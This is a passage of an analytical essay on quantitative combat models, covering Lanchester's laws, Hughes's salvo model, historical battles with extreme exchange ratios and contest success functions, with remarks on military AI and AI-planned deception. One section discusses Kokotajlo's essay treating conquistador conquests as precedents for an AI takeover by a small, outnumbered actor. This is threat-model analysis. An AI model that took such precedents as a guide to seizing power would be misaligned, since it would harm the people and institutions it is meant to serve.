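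Shared luck has the same effect on a Lanchester battle. Under the square law, an army of 1,050 facing 950 loses its whole advantage if all its units become 18% less effective. Suppose shared luck shifts the relative quality of the two sides by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 20%. At 21 against 19, this lowers the larger side's chance of winning only from 71% to about 68%. At 1,050 against 950, the chance falls from over 99.9% to about 83%, and even with about a million on each side, the same ratio would give no more than 84%. The decisiveness exponent therefore levels off at about 16 as armies grow, and only reducing the shared luck can raise it further.

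Liang and Zhong similarly argue that the fog of war is greater in large engagements, so the random swings in their equations grow in proportion to the armies. With ten times as many troops, the swings are ten times as large, so a 10% edge is worth the same at every scale. Proportional growth and complete independence are both strong assumptions, and evidence is needed to determine how much luck is actually shared.

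The historical evidence is limited. Perry (2009), in *Application of Black Scholes Complexity Concepts to Combat Modelling*, borrowed from a model of share prices in which random shocks from the wider market move each stock's price. He added a similar random term to Lanchester's equations to represent a battle's environment, and argued that casualty figures should then follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. About 1,500 historical figures fitted that shape closely, except for the smallest battles, which records tend to miss. Starting army sizes followed a different curve, so the casualty distribution did not simply reflect army size. Still, final totals from many battles can't show whether the units within one battle shared their luck.

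The effect of chance also depends on how long conditions last compared with the battle. *A Lanchester‐type model of combat with stochastic rates* (Karmeshu and Jaiswal, 1986) lets attrition rates switch at random between states of the environment, and separately analyses the case where the switches are very fast compared with the battle. Good and bad spells then have time to average out, as when the weather changes hourly during a month-long campaign. A fog that covers a whole one-day battle has no time to average out, so chance affects the result more.

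Shared error is easier to measure in AI systems than in armies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, compared with fewer than one item expected if their errors had been independent. Judging text is very different from combat, but drones that all run the same model would presumably make the same mistakes at least as often as the nine judges did.

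Human juries have the same weakness. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List call Condorcet's convergence to certainty "seemingly unrealistic" because jurors all see the same body of evidence. Adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading.

### Many small contests or one large gamble

If the favourite has a 55% chance of winning each independent round, its opponent has a 45% chance of winning a single round but only a 16% chance of winning a series of 101. This gives a weaker side a reason to seek one large gamble.

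The size of a battle is a poor guide to how much its result depends on chance. When 1,050 fight 950 and casualties are independent, the larger side is nearly certain to win because the many small pieces of luck mostly cancel out. Splitting the armies changes little, since the larger side wins a majority of 51 separate battles of 21 against 19 about 99.9% of the time. But if a thousand skirmishes all depend on the same untested code, the overall result is still a gamble, because it depends mostly on whether the code works.

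A stronger side can therefore gain more from variety than from additional engagements. In the example of the good and bad plans, the stronger side won a series of 1,001 rounds only half the time. If it divides the rounds equally among ten plans, each with an independent 50% chance of being good, it wins the series about 84% of the time, although its average chance of winning each round is still 55%. The drawback is that it must fight most rounds with plans its commanders like less than their first choice. Similarly, a country with slightly better AI gets its largest edge in each engagement by running its best model everywhere, but a flaw in that model would then affect every engagement.

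## Missile salvos and the advantage of striking first

In Lanchester's equations, fire is continuous and each loss weakens that side's return fire. But missile ships can each launch a salvo, a group of missiles fired at once, before the enemy's missiles arrive, so a fleet that is about to lose every ship can still do its full damage. Ships can also shoot down incoming missiles, which is rarely possible with shells. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the salvo model for such battles. He set it out in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) and in a journal article, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). According to Wills (2022), the model has become a standard way to understand combat with cruise missiles.

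The larger each salvo, the further the result departs from Lanchester's square law. Hughes takes an example from Bradley Fiske, in which a force of 1,000 fights one of 500. If each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to 10% of the firing side's own, the larger force has 841 left, close to the 866 the square law gives. If each salvo destroys as much strength as the firing side has, the larger force has 500 left, as under the linear law.

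### The loss equations

The model describes each side with four numbers:

- A and B are the numbers of ships on the two sides.
- α and β are the accurate missiles that each ship of A and B fires in a salvo. (In the Lanchester equations, the same letters stood for kill rates.)
- y and z are the incoming missiles that each ship of A and B intercepts.
- w and x are the hits needed to put one ship of A and B out of action.

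Each side's losses are the missiles that get through, divided by the hits each ship can take:

Ships lost by A = (βB − yA) / w

Ships lost by B = (αA − zB) / x

A negative result counts as zero, and neither side can lose more ships than it has. "Out of action" means unable to fight for the rest of the battle. Sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action. Lesser damage weakens a fleet in proportion, so the loss of half a ship means one ship at half strength.

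Suppose each side has three ships, and each ship fires four accurate missiles, intercepts two and is disabled by the second hit. If both sides fire at once, 12 missiles fly each way and six get through, which is enough to disable all three ships on each side. The table shows what happens if side A has one advantage and everything else stays the same.

| Side A's advantage | Ships A loses | Ships B loses |
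|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Each ship fires five missiles | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Each ship survives until the third hit | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Each ship intercepts three missiles | 1.5 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One extra ship | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| A detects B and fires first | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The extra missiles make no difference, because four per ship were already enough to destroy the enemy. Firing first saves the whole fleet, even if the ships are no better.

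An extra ship brings more missiles, more interceptors and more hull to absorb hits. Hughes found that the number of ships was the only attribute that consistently gave an advantage. A fleet outnumbered two to one can match its opponent if each of its ships has twice the firepower, defence and staying power. Doubling staying power is hard. Jehu Chase, Lanchester's American forerunner, doubted that a ship of twice the size could be made twice as hard to disable. Records of ship damage from the Second World War support his doubt, since large ships needed much less ordnance per ton to sink or disable than small ones did.

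### The saturation threshold

The three ships in the example can intercept a total of six missiles, so a salvo of six or fewer does no damage. Each missile beyond the sixth disables half a ship, so twelve disable all three. In general, side B starts to take damage when the salvo exceeds zB missiles, and all of its ships are disabled at (z + x)B.

The gap between those two points depends on how the ships protect themselves. If each ship can intercept ten missiles but is destroyed by two hits, a salvo of 30 does nothing, while a salvo of 36, only 20% larger, destroys the fleet. If each ship can intercept only two missiles but takes ten hits to destroy, damage begins after six missiles and the fleet is destroyed only at 36, six times as many. Armstrong (2007), in *Effective attacks in the salvo combat model*, likewise found that the firepower needed for an effective attack depends on the balance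 between active defence and staying power as well as on the target's total strength.

A small edge can therefore decide the battle or make no difference, depending on how many missiles each ship can intercept. In a battle between two otherwise equal fleets of three ships, suppose one side fires five missiles per ship and the other fires four, a 25% advantage. If each ship intercepts two missiles, the fleets still destroy each other. If each intercepts six, nothing gets through. But if each intercepts four, the better-armed side puts half the enemy fleet out of action without taking a hit, and its second salvo finishes the rest.

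### Luck in the salvo

Missiles sometimes fail and defences sometimes let missiles through, so the threshold is less sharp in practice. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) replaces the fixed numbers with random ones. In one example, six ships face six, with the same average firepower, defence and staying power as the ships in the table. Under the original equations, both fleets lose every ship. With chance included, both fleets are wiped out only 29% of the time. Each side has a 25% chance of being the only survivor, and in the remaining 21% of battles both have ships left.

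When ships have more firepower relative to defence, one extra ship makes a large difference. In another of Armstrong's examples, each ship fires up to eight missiles and has three interceptors, and each missile or interceptor works 68% of the time. At six against six, each side has a 19% chance of eliminating the other and keeping some ships of its own. A seventh ship raises that chance to 67%, whereas under the original equations it makes victory certain. The yardstick formula can't reproduce these figures because it always produces a winner, while the six-against-six fight has no winner 62% of the time.

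Armstrong also found that the best choice of weapons depends on a navy's relative strength. A stronger fleet does well with a balance of offensive and defensive missiles. A weaker fleet with the same balance is outclassed in both offense and defense, so it should concentrate on whichever suits its mission. These results assume that each missile succeeds or fails independently. When Armstrong compared the random model with simulations of 486 scenarios, it generally performed very well, but less well when the missiles' successes were correlated, as they would be if a salvo shared a guidance fault.

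### What firing first is worth

Aircraft carriers provided the first large test of salvo warfare. Hughes treats a carrier's aircraft as one salvo and estimates that in 1942 an average strike put about one enemy carrier out of action. In that year's four big carrier battles, 13 of the 23 carriers went out of action.

On that estimate, if three carriers and two attack each other at the same moment, the larger force destroys the smaller but has only one carrier left. Under continuous fire it would have lost the equivalent of about 0.76 of a carrier. If the three find and attack the two first, they lose nothing. If superior scouting (finding and tracking the enemy) lets the two strike first, they reduce the three to one and then have the larger force.

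By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to subtract intercepted aircraft from the attacking force to match the results of that year's carrier battle off the Marianas. Strong defences reduce the value of firing first, because the attacker may destroy too few ships to prevent a heavy counterattack.

Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, calculated how the advantage of firing first trades off against having more ships. In the main example, four ships face five. Each ship fires four missiles, intercepts two and is put out of action by three hits. If both sides fire at once, the smaller force loses all four ships and the larger loses two. If the smaller force fires first, the larger still loses two ships, but its three survivors can then put only 1.33 ships out of action.

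Firing first can't make up for a much larger gap in numbers. By the same equations, four ships that fire first at six destroy 1.33 of them and then lose 3.56. Against eight, their salvo destroys none, so the order of fire makes no difference. According to Armstrong, each ship that fires first in this scenario is worth 1.74 ships that fire second, but solving the paper's equations for equal proportional losses gives about 1.27.

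The order of fire also stops mattering when both sides' defences are too strong to penetrate. Between these extremes, firing first reduces a fleet's losses by a larger proportion when the fleet is strong, and by a smaller proportion when the enemy has more or tougher ships. When the model includes chance, even a much stronger fleet has some reason to fire first, because a weaker enemy might get a missile through by luck.

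Armstrong applied the random version to the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, when American and Japanese carriers attacked each other at about the same time. Striking first would have helped the Americans more than an additional carrier. If they had struck second, they would probably have lost their task force and Port Moresby, in New Guinea. In an earlier paper, *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, Armstrong and Powell found that the same forces could have produced a wide range of results, so the actual result is weak evidence of which side was stronger.

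### When a first strike falls short

To fire first, a fleet has to find the enemy without being found. Fleets have also gained the first shot through strategic surprise, as at Pearl Harbor, or better positioning, as in the Philippine Sea in 1944. Hughes includes detection by multiplying each side's accurate missiles by its scouting effectiveness and its interceptions by its alertness, both numbers between 0 and 1. A modest failure in either can decide the battle. In the three-ship example, a fleet with scouting effectiveness of 0.5 delivers six accurate missiles instead of 12, and the enemy intercepts all six. If each ship can intercept four missiles, a fully alert fleet stops all 12 missiles in a salvo, while a half-alert one stops six and loses every ship.

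Hughes reports a 1990 study by Thomas Beall, a naval officer, that tested the continuous-fire and salvo equations on 14 battles from the two world wars. The equations reproduced the results fairly well once Beall supplied what had happened in each battle, including hit rates, when each ship opened fire and which targets it chose. Nobody has that information before a battle, so the equations are better at explaining why a battle turned out as it did than at forecasting the next one. When Hughes wrote, no missile battle between large fleets had tested them.

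Ammunition is a further constraint, but the basic equations cover only one salvo and do not include the ammunition remaining afterward. Suppose three ships can stop 12 missiles at a time but carry only 24 interceptors in total. If two hits disable each ship, a single salvo of 18 missiles destroys the fleet. An attacker that can launch only 12 at a time needs 30 missiles. Its first two salvos do no damage but use up all the interceptors, and six more missiles then destroy the fleet.

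A fleet can also spread out, so that finding one ship doesn't expose the rest. If the enemy finds only one of the three ships in the original example, the other two can fire back with eight missiles. The enemy intercepts six and loses one ship. However, separated ships can't defend each other. Three ships that can each intercept four missiles can stop a salvo of 12 if they are together, but a ship on its own would be lost to the same salvo. Hughes therefore recommends dispersal when offensive power is overwhelming and concentration when defences are strong enough to matter.

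Retaliation also has a threshold. In the same example, two surviving ships can put one of the attacker's ships out of action, but a single survivor's four missiles all fail. A conventional force that partly survives may therefore be unable to punish its attacker. Nuclear retaliation is very different, because a single weapon that gets through could do unacceptable damage. Forces that can survive a first strike weaken the case for preventive war. RAND, the American research organisation, similarly argues that passive defences, which protect forces without shooting down incoming weapons, can help persuade an adversary that its preferred attack is too risky and unlikely to succeed.

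Even a strike that hits its targets may not achieve its purpose. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, with AI tools helping to analyse intelligence and prioritise targets. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed in that war despite the help of AI. An attack can also succeed without hitting anything. The salvo equations would give a value of zero to the German torpedo attack at Jutland in 1916, which scored no hits but made the British commander turn away, allowing the German battleships to escape.

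### Hiding and finding with AI

AI could increase the advantage of striking first by making forces easier to find, or reduce it by making them easier to hide. The RAND report by Burdette and colleagues also examines this competition between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the report predicts that the fog of war will persist, and could even thicken, although AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can.

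This is because AI can also plan deception. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would flood an enemy with misleading data. In the RAND version, such a system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. It could also deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often relied on talented amateurs, but software could plan new ones and adjust them continuously.

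Better detection software might expose the fakes, but according to War on the Rocks, it needs genuine examples for comparison. A careful hider would limit the enemy's access to genuine signals, and could add signs of forgery to its real radio traffic so that real and fake signals look alike.

ScienceBlog reports two reasons why even a superintelligent finder would remain limited. The first is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This reason is weaker because the hardest cases may be rare and an attacker needs only a picture good enough to aim with. The second, firmer limit is that no intelligence can analyse information it doesn't have, although the finder can gather more by buying sensors or sending drones to look more closely.

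The balance may already be moving towards the hiders. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that American officials think the information environment is much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse. Their concern is broader than the location of ships and missiles, so it supports RAND's forecast only indirectly.

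In the salvo model, a few good decoys can save a fleet. Suppose the three ships from the original example sail with three decoys that the enemy can't tell from ships. A salvo of 12 missiles, spread evenly over the six targets, sends only six at the real ships, which intercept them all. The attacker would have to fire 24 missiles to destroy the fleet. If the attacker's AI recognises one decoy, however, the 12 missiles destroy 0.6 of a ship. If it recognises two, they destroy 1.5 ships, and if it recognises all three, they destroy the whole fleet. The defender can then make the fleet safe from 12 missiles again by adding three decoys that the AI can't recognise.

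## Battles with extreme exchange ratios

In a few battles, one side destroyed a large enemy force and lost almost nobody. The exchange ratio (one side's losses divided by the other's) can reach 50 or 100 to 1 in such battles. Some writers on AI think these victories show what a technological lead could achieve. How far the battles support that view depends on how large the capability gaps were and how much of each gap came from technology.

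### Cajamarca and the conquest of empires

On 16 November 1532, Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in the Peruvian town of Cajamarca, 62 of them on horseback, with four small cannons and a dozen early firearms. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war and was camped nearby with an army estimated at 30,000 to 80,000. Pizarro invited Atahualpa into the town square, hid his men in the surrounding buildings and attacked on a signal. In about half an hour the Spaniards killed 2,000 or more people and took Atahualpa prisoner. In most accounts no Spaniards died, though Pizarro was cut on the hand. The army outside the town fled without fighting.

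Spanish participants wrote nearly all the eyewitness accounts, and they had reason to exaggerate the danger they had faced. According to one of them, Atahualpa's attendants had slings and stones hidden under their clothes. The only Inca account, which a relative of Atahualpa dictated decades later, describes people who had come without weapons for battle. In either version, the Spaniards ambushed a few thousand courtiers and guards and never fought the main army. Lanchester's equations can't usefully measure how good the Spaniards were, because a side that loses nobody has an infinite quality ratio. Hughes's salvo model fits the ambush better, because it allows a side that strikes first to avoid all return fire.

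Pizarro is one of three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts. The others are Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. The essay responds to the view that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. All three men started with far less power than the societies they attacked.

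The essay cautions that Kokotajlo is not a historian and that a set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported having read more history and still holding the same overall opinion.

The conquerors had a great deal of local help, so a few hundred Europeans did not defeat an empire by themselves. When the Spaniards reached the Inca capital, Cusco, a year after Cajamarca, there were fewer than 300 of them and perhaps 40,000 local allies. About 98% of Cortés's army was native. By recruiting allies, a weak newcomer can avoid having to outmatch everyone at once. In the earlier example, a leader with strength 110 had almost no chance against the combined strength of four rivals with 100 each at a decisiveness exponent of 10. If it persuades two of them to join it, the strengths become 310 against 200, and it wins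 about 99% of the time.

Disease also makes the American conquests weaker evidence about weapons and strategy. Smallpox killed much of the population of the Aztec capital during the war with Cortés, and an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the Inca civil war. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, though, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as the Portuguese.

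The objection that these cases were selected because they succeeded is harder to answer. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, later led some 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States, conquered nothing and died there. If each such expedition had only a 10% chance of success, twenty of them would still produce at least one conquest 88% of the time. The three famous cases therefore show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would. Knowing that it can happen may be enough for someone worried about an AI takeover, which needs to happen only once.

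### Omdurman: fitting a quality ratio

Better numbers exist for the Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan. On 2 September 1898, about 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. In *The River War*, Winston Churchill, who was there as a young cavalry officer, put the Mahdists at about 50,000, although other estimates go as low as 35,000. Kitchener's force had modern rifles, Maxim machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile, while many of the Mahdists had only spears.

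By Churchill's figures, Kitchener's army had 482 men killed or wounded. The Mahdists had 9,700 killed and between 10,000 and 16,000 wounded, or 41 to 53 casualties for each one in Kitchener's army. The victors made the count, partly on the field and partly later, and other tallies put the Mahdist dead closer to 12,000.

The square law gives the quality ratio that would produce these losses. Since αA² − βB² stays constant during a battle, the change in αA² must equal the change in βB², so

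α/β = (B₀² − B²) / (A₀² − A²)

Kitchener's army, side A, fell from 25,800 to 25,318. The Mahdists fell from 50,000 to between 24,300 and 30,300, leaving out about 5,000 prisoners. The formula gives a quality ratio between 64 and 78. Starting the Mahdists at 35,000 lowers the ratio to between 40 and 46.

The calculation assumes the square law and solves for the quality ratio that makes it fit, so the resulting 64 reflects not just weapons but everything else that affected the losses, including training, terrain, the gunboats and the plans of both commanders. Under the linear law, the same casualties give a ratio between 41 and 53. The ratio also depends on which troops are counted as having taken part. The first Mahdist assault involved about 14,000 men, who suffered some 4,000 casualties and inflicted about 155. Treated as a separate battle against Kitchener's whole army, that assault gives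 a quality ratio of only about 12.

The Mahdist plan made Kitchener's weapons unusually effective. The Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, sent the first wave across an open plain in daylight, under artillery fire that began at about 3,000 yards. The later attacks were supposed to arrive together but came one after another. Even so, a brigade under Hector MacDonald had barely three rounds per man left when reinforcements reached it.

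Churchill writes that Kitchener's officers had greatly feared an attack the night before, when they couldn't have opened fire beyond 400 yards and a break in the line might have destroyed the army. At night, the same soldiers with the same weapons would have had a much lower quality ratio.

### 73 Easting: what the technology needed

The Gulf War of 1991 was even more lopsided and is much better documented. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) counts 240 deaths among the 795,000 troops of the American-led Coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published prewar forecast overestimated the casualties by a factor of three, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

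One of the war's main tank battles took place near a map line called 73 Easting on 26 February. Three American cavalry troops advanced through a sandstorm and attacked an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions. One troop, with nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradley armored vehicles, destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. Across the whole battle, including Iraqi counterattacks, the Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one of their 68 to Iraqi fire and apparently another to friendly fire. One American died, and there were about 600 Iraqi casualties. The American military and the Institute for Defense Analyses later reconstructed each vehicle's movements minute by minute.

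Better tanks are the obvious explanation. The M1A1's thermal sights could find targets through the sandstorm, while the Iraqi crews could see only a short distance. But Biddle points out that American Marines, mostly in 1960s tanks without those sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly trained opposing force that simulated the Iraqis' T-72 tanks. (That force also fights on the same ground all year, which must help.)

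Superior skill doesn't explain the result by itself either. Israel arguably had about as large a skill advantage in 1967 but lost soldiers at more than ten times the rate. Iraqi surrenders don't fully explain it, because although many conscripts near the border gave up, the Republican Guard fired back and counterattacked after losing its positions. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and by Biddle's most cautious count, the crews of at least 600 fought back.

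Biddle argues that advanced technology and a difference in skill multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles couldn't stop a tank round, and they made the vehicles easy to locate on the flat desert. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. Weeks of air attack had taught crews to leave their tanks and take shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack arrived. Each mistake would have hurt an army in any period, but it was disastrous against an enemy with thermal sights and complete control of the air. The Americans also needed the skill to exploit these mistakes, and 85% of their shots hit.

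Analysts then reran the battle in a computer simulation, changing two Iraqi mistakes (the poor positions and the lack of warning), two American technologies (thermal sights and control of the air) and the American formation. Control of the air mattered mainly because it kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 2 |
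| Poor positions only | Both | About 2 |
| No warning only | Both | 5 |
| Neither | Both | Almost 50 |
| Both | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Both | Neither | 40 |
| Both | Both, but the attackers arrive strung out | More than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The exchange ratio went from 43:1 in the Americans' favour to about 5:3 against them, with no change in either side's equipment. Dug-in Iraqi tanks stayed hidden until the Americans were close enough for the defenders to see, so thermal sights could not detect the tanks at long range.

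"Multiplied" describes these results only loosely. If the effects simply added up, thermal sights would save the same number of American vehicles whatever the Iraqis did. They saved about 14 when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about 37 when the only mistake was poor positions. Strict multiplication doesn't fit either. Correcting the warning alone left American losses about the same, and correcting the positions alone raised them by a factor of 2.5, so the Americans should have lost about five vehicles when both were corrected, but they lost almost 50. Either mistake was enough to let the technology work, so the Iraqis had to avoid both to inflict heavy losses.

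A year later, Biddle (1997) replied to several critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press thought that either technology or skill alone would have been enough for the Coalition. His evidence for skill was Burqan, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defenders have often done this, but the Coalition mostly attacked prepared positions, where attackers usually suffer heavy losses.

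As evidence for the role of technology, Press cited Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at close range and still lost badly. This suggested that the M1 was nearly invulnerable. By Biddle's count, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored no more than 11 hits between them. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour, and a better-trained enemy would have looked for such shots.

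Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts preferred to explain the war by the Coalition's better situational awareness, and objected that Biddle's argument rested almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle. The simulation takes up about eight of the article's 40 pages, as Biddle pointed out, and the comparisons with the Marines, the training centre and earlier wars don't depend on it, but the precise losses in the table do. The software gives troops American-level skill unless the analyst adds a mistake, so the row without Iraqi mistakes represents Iraqi tanks with American-quality crews. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the real Iraqi army could have avoided disaster by correcting two mistakes.

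Biddle and Press disagree partly about what needs explaining. Biddle was explaining why the Coalition lost so few people, and nobody had been surprised that it won. Press could be wrong about the loss rate and still be right that either advantage would have been enough to win.

### Winning the exchange and losing the war

An army can inflict more losses than it suffers and still lose the battle. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000 under the square law, and each of the 1,000 is eight times as effective as an enemy soldier, just short of the nine times needed to draw. The smaller army is wiped out after killing 2,000 of the enemy, two for every soldier it loses.

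In the First Indochina War (1946–54), France fought the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam. Roughly 75,000 French and colonial soldiers died, not counting their Vietnamese allies. Estimates of Viet Minh deaths run from about 175,000 to 300,000. Ho Chi Minh, the Viet Minh leader, had reportedly warned the French that they could kill ten of his men for each one they lost and would still tire first. In May 1954 the Viet Minh captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu. They probably had more men killed than the French, but they took around 10,000 prisoners, and within months France agreed to leave.

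The French still had soldiers when they gave up. They stopped fighting because Indochina was no longer worth the war to them, whereas the Viet Minh were fighting for their own country.

The Coalition won only a limited victory in the 1991 Gulf War, despite achieving the best exchange ratio in modern warfare. It freed Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein remained in power in Iraq for another 12 years, partly because the Coalition chose not to march on Baghdad.

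Uncrewed weapons make exchange ratios harder to interpret, because one side may lose only machines. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks hidden near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones struck up to 20 and destroyed about ten. People flew the drones remotely, and the Ukrainians said software could keep a drone on course if it lost its signal.

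Ukraine used nearly 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed, if the American estimate of ten is right. That looks like a bad exchange if every machine counts equally, but it was extremely good in money, since each drone cost a tiny fraction of the price of a bomber, and Russia no longer builds some of the types that were hit. But the raid didn't end the war, and AI deserves only part of the credit, because the raid took about 18 months to prepare and depended on surprise.

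### How large the gaps were

At Omdurman, Kitchener's army was outnumbered by nearly two to one, so under the square law it needed a quality ratio of about 3.8 to have an even chance. The lower fitted ratio of 64 is 17 times that. In the yardstick formula, a strength ratio of 17 gives a 94% chance of victory if the decisiveness exponent is 1, and over 99% if it is 2. Kitchener's victory is therefore almost equally likely whether small advantages matter a lot or very little.

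The gap at 73 Easting is harder to estimate. Assuming 113 Iraqi vehicles faced 68 American ones, the square law gives a quality ratio of about 95 if the Americans lost one vehicle and about 48 if they lost two. Counting a single Bradley, apparently hit by other Americans, as the second loss therefore halves the estimate. Extreme exchange ratios always have this weakness because they divide by a very small number.

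For the simulation, the same method gives a quality ratio of about 45 with both Iraqi mistakes and only about 1.4 without them. The outnumbered Americans would have needed about 2.8 to break even. The 1.4 figure includes the defenders' advantage from being dug in, so it understates how much better the American tanks were. Still, most of the apparent gap in quality disappeared once the crews were equally competent.

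Biddle suggests that new weapons may widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies while doing little to change wars between equally skilled ones. If the same is true of military AI, a country with a modest lead could beat a badly run army with very few losses but gain much less against a rival that knows how to hide, spread out and keep watch. This is still a hypothesis from one war, and testing it would require many battles between forces of similar strength. The battles in this section can't provide that test because none of them was close.

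## Contest success functions: the ratio form and the difference form

Formulas for the chance of winning disagree most about close contests. Economists mainly use two, one based on the ratio of the two sides' strengths and the other on the difference between them.

### Twenty against ten, and 110 against 100

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form to study lobbying, in which firms spend money to win a favour, such as a monopoly, from a government. If C1 and C2 are the strengths of the two sides (counted in money, effort or soldiers), side 1's chance of winning is

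p = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

This is the yardstick formula written with two strengths in place of their ratio, so m is again the decisiveness exponent. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, as in a raffle where each unit of strength is a ticket.

Hirshleifer argued in 1989 that economists had ignored a second family of formulas. The difference form is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

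Here exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and k sets how much each unit of lead raises a side's odds. With k at 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, each extra unit multiplies those odds by about 1.04. A lead of ten units therefore gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, however large the two forces are.

| Strengths | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
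|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 1,010 against 1,000 | 50.2% | 60% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 98% |
| 0 against 10 | 0% | 40% |

Neither form is more decisive than the other in general. Compared with the ratio form, the difference form gives the stronger side a lower chance of winning at 20 against 10 and a much higher one at 200 against 100. Before estimating how much a 10% edge raises the chance of winning, an analyst has to decide whether increasing both sides by the same factor makes the leader more likely to win, as in the difference form, or leaves the odds unchanged, as in the ratio form.

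### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Under the ratio form, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, even to an opponent with a single soldier. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because a country that surrenders usually keeps something. Even without resistance, the victor has to spend money and effort to find and seize the spoils. Under the difference form with k at 0.04, a side with no forces gets 12% against an enemy of 50 and 2% against an enemy of 100. The argument is more convincing when p stands for a share of the prize than when it stands for the probability of winning, because a country that surrenders may well keep 12% of its wealth but is very unlikely to have a 12% chance of winning the war.

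Hirshleifer's other argument is that an army gains most from extra soldiers when they take it from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He cited the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions". The military historian Trevor Dupuy had drawn curves for Second World War battles between Allied and German forces, and they were steepest close to equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small offset from equal strength to the better performance of German units.

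If the enemy's strength stays fixed, the probability of winning in the difference form always rises fastest when the two sides are equal. In the ratio form it rises fastest earlier, at 58% of the enemy's strength when the exponent m is 2, and at the first soldier when m is 1. Ewerhart (2021) proves in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that this flaw is not limited to Tullock's formula. No smooth formula that depends only on the ratio, treats both sides alike and always rewards extra strength can rise fastest exactly at equality, because each additional soldier is a smaller percentage of a larger army. The flaw hardly matters when m is high, though. When m is 10, the probability rises fastest at 98% of the enemy's strength.

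Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with uniform terrain, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited battles where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners get tired or distracted.

Refuges and tired winners are good reasons to expect the losing side to keep something, but they don't explain why 1,010 against 1,000 should be as uneven as 20 against 10. A formula can protect the loser without treating those two contests as equally uneven. *Contest success functions with luck* (Yu, 2025) analyses a version of the ratio form that adds a constant, called luck, to each side's score. If the constant is 10 and m is 1, the stronger side has a 60% chance at 20 against 10, as in the difference form, but only 52% at 110 against 100, as in the ratio form. A side with nothing has a 33% chance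 against an enemy of 10 and a 1% chance against an enemy of 1,000.

A similar constant can represent draws. Jia and Skaperdas describe it as a third contestant, "Nature", whose strength never changes and whose victory means that neither side wins. If Nature's strength is 10 and m is 1, a contest between strengths of 20 and 10 ends in a draw 25% of the time, and a contest between strengths of 110 and 100 does so about 5% of the time.

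### The same curve on a different scale

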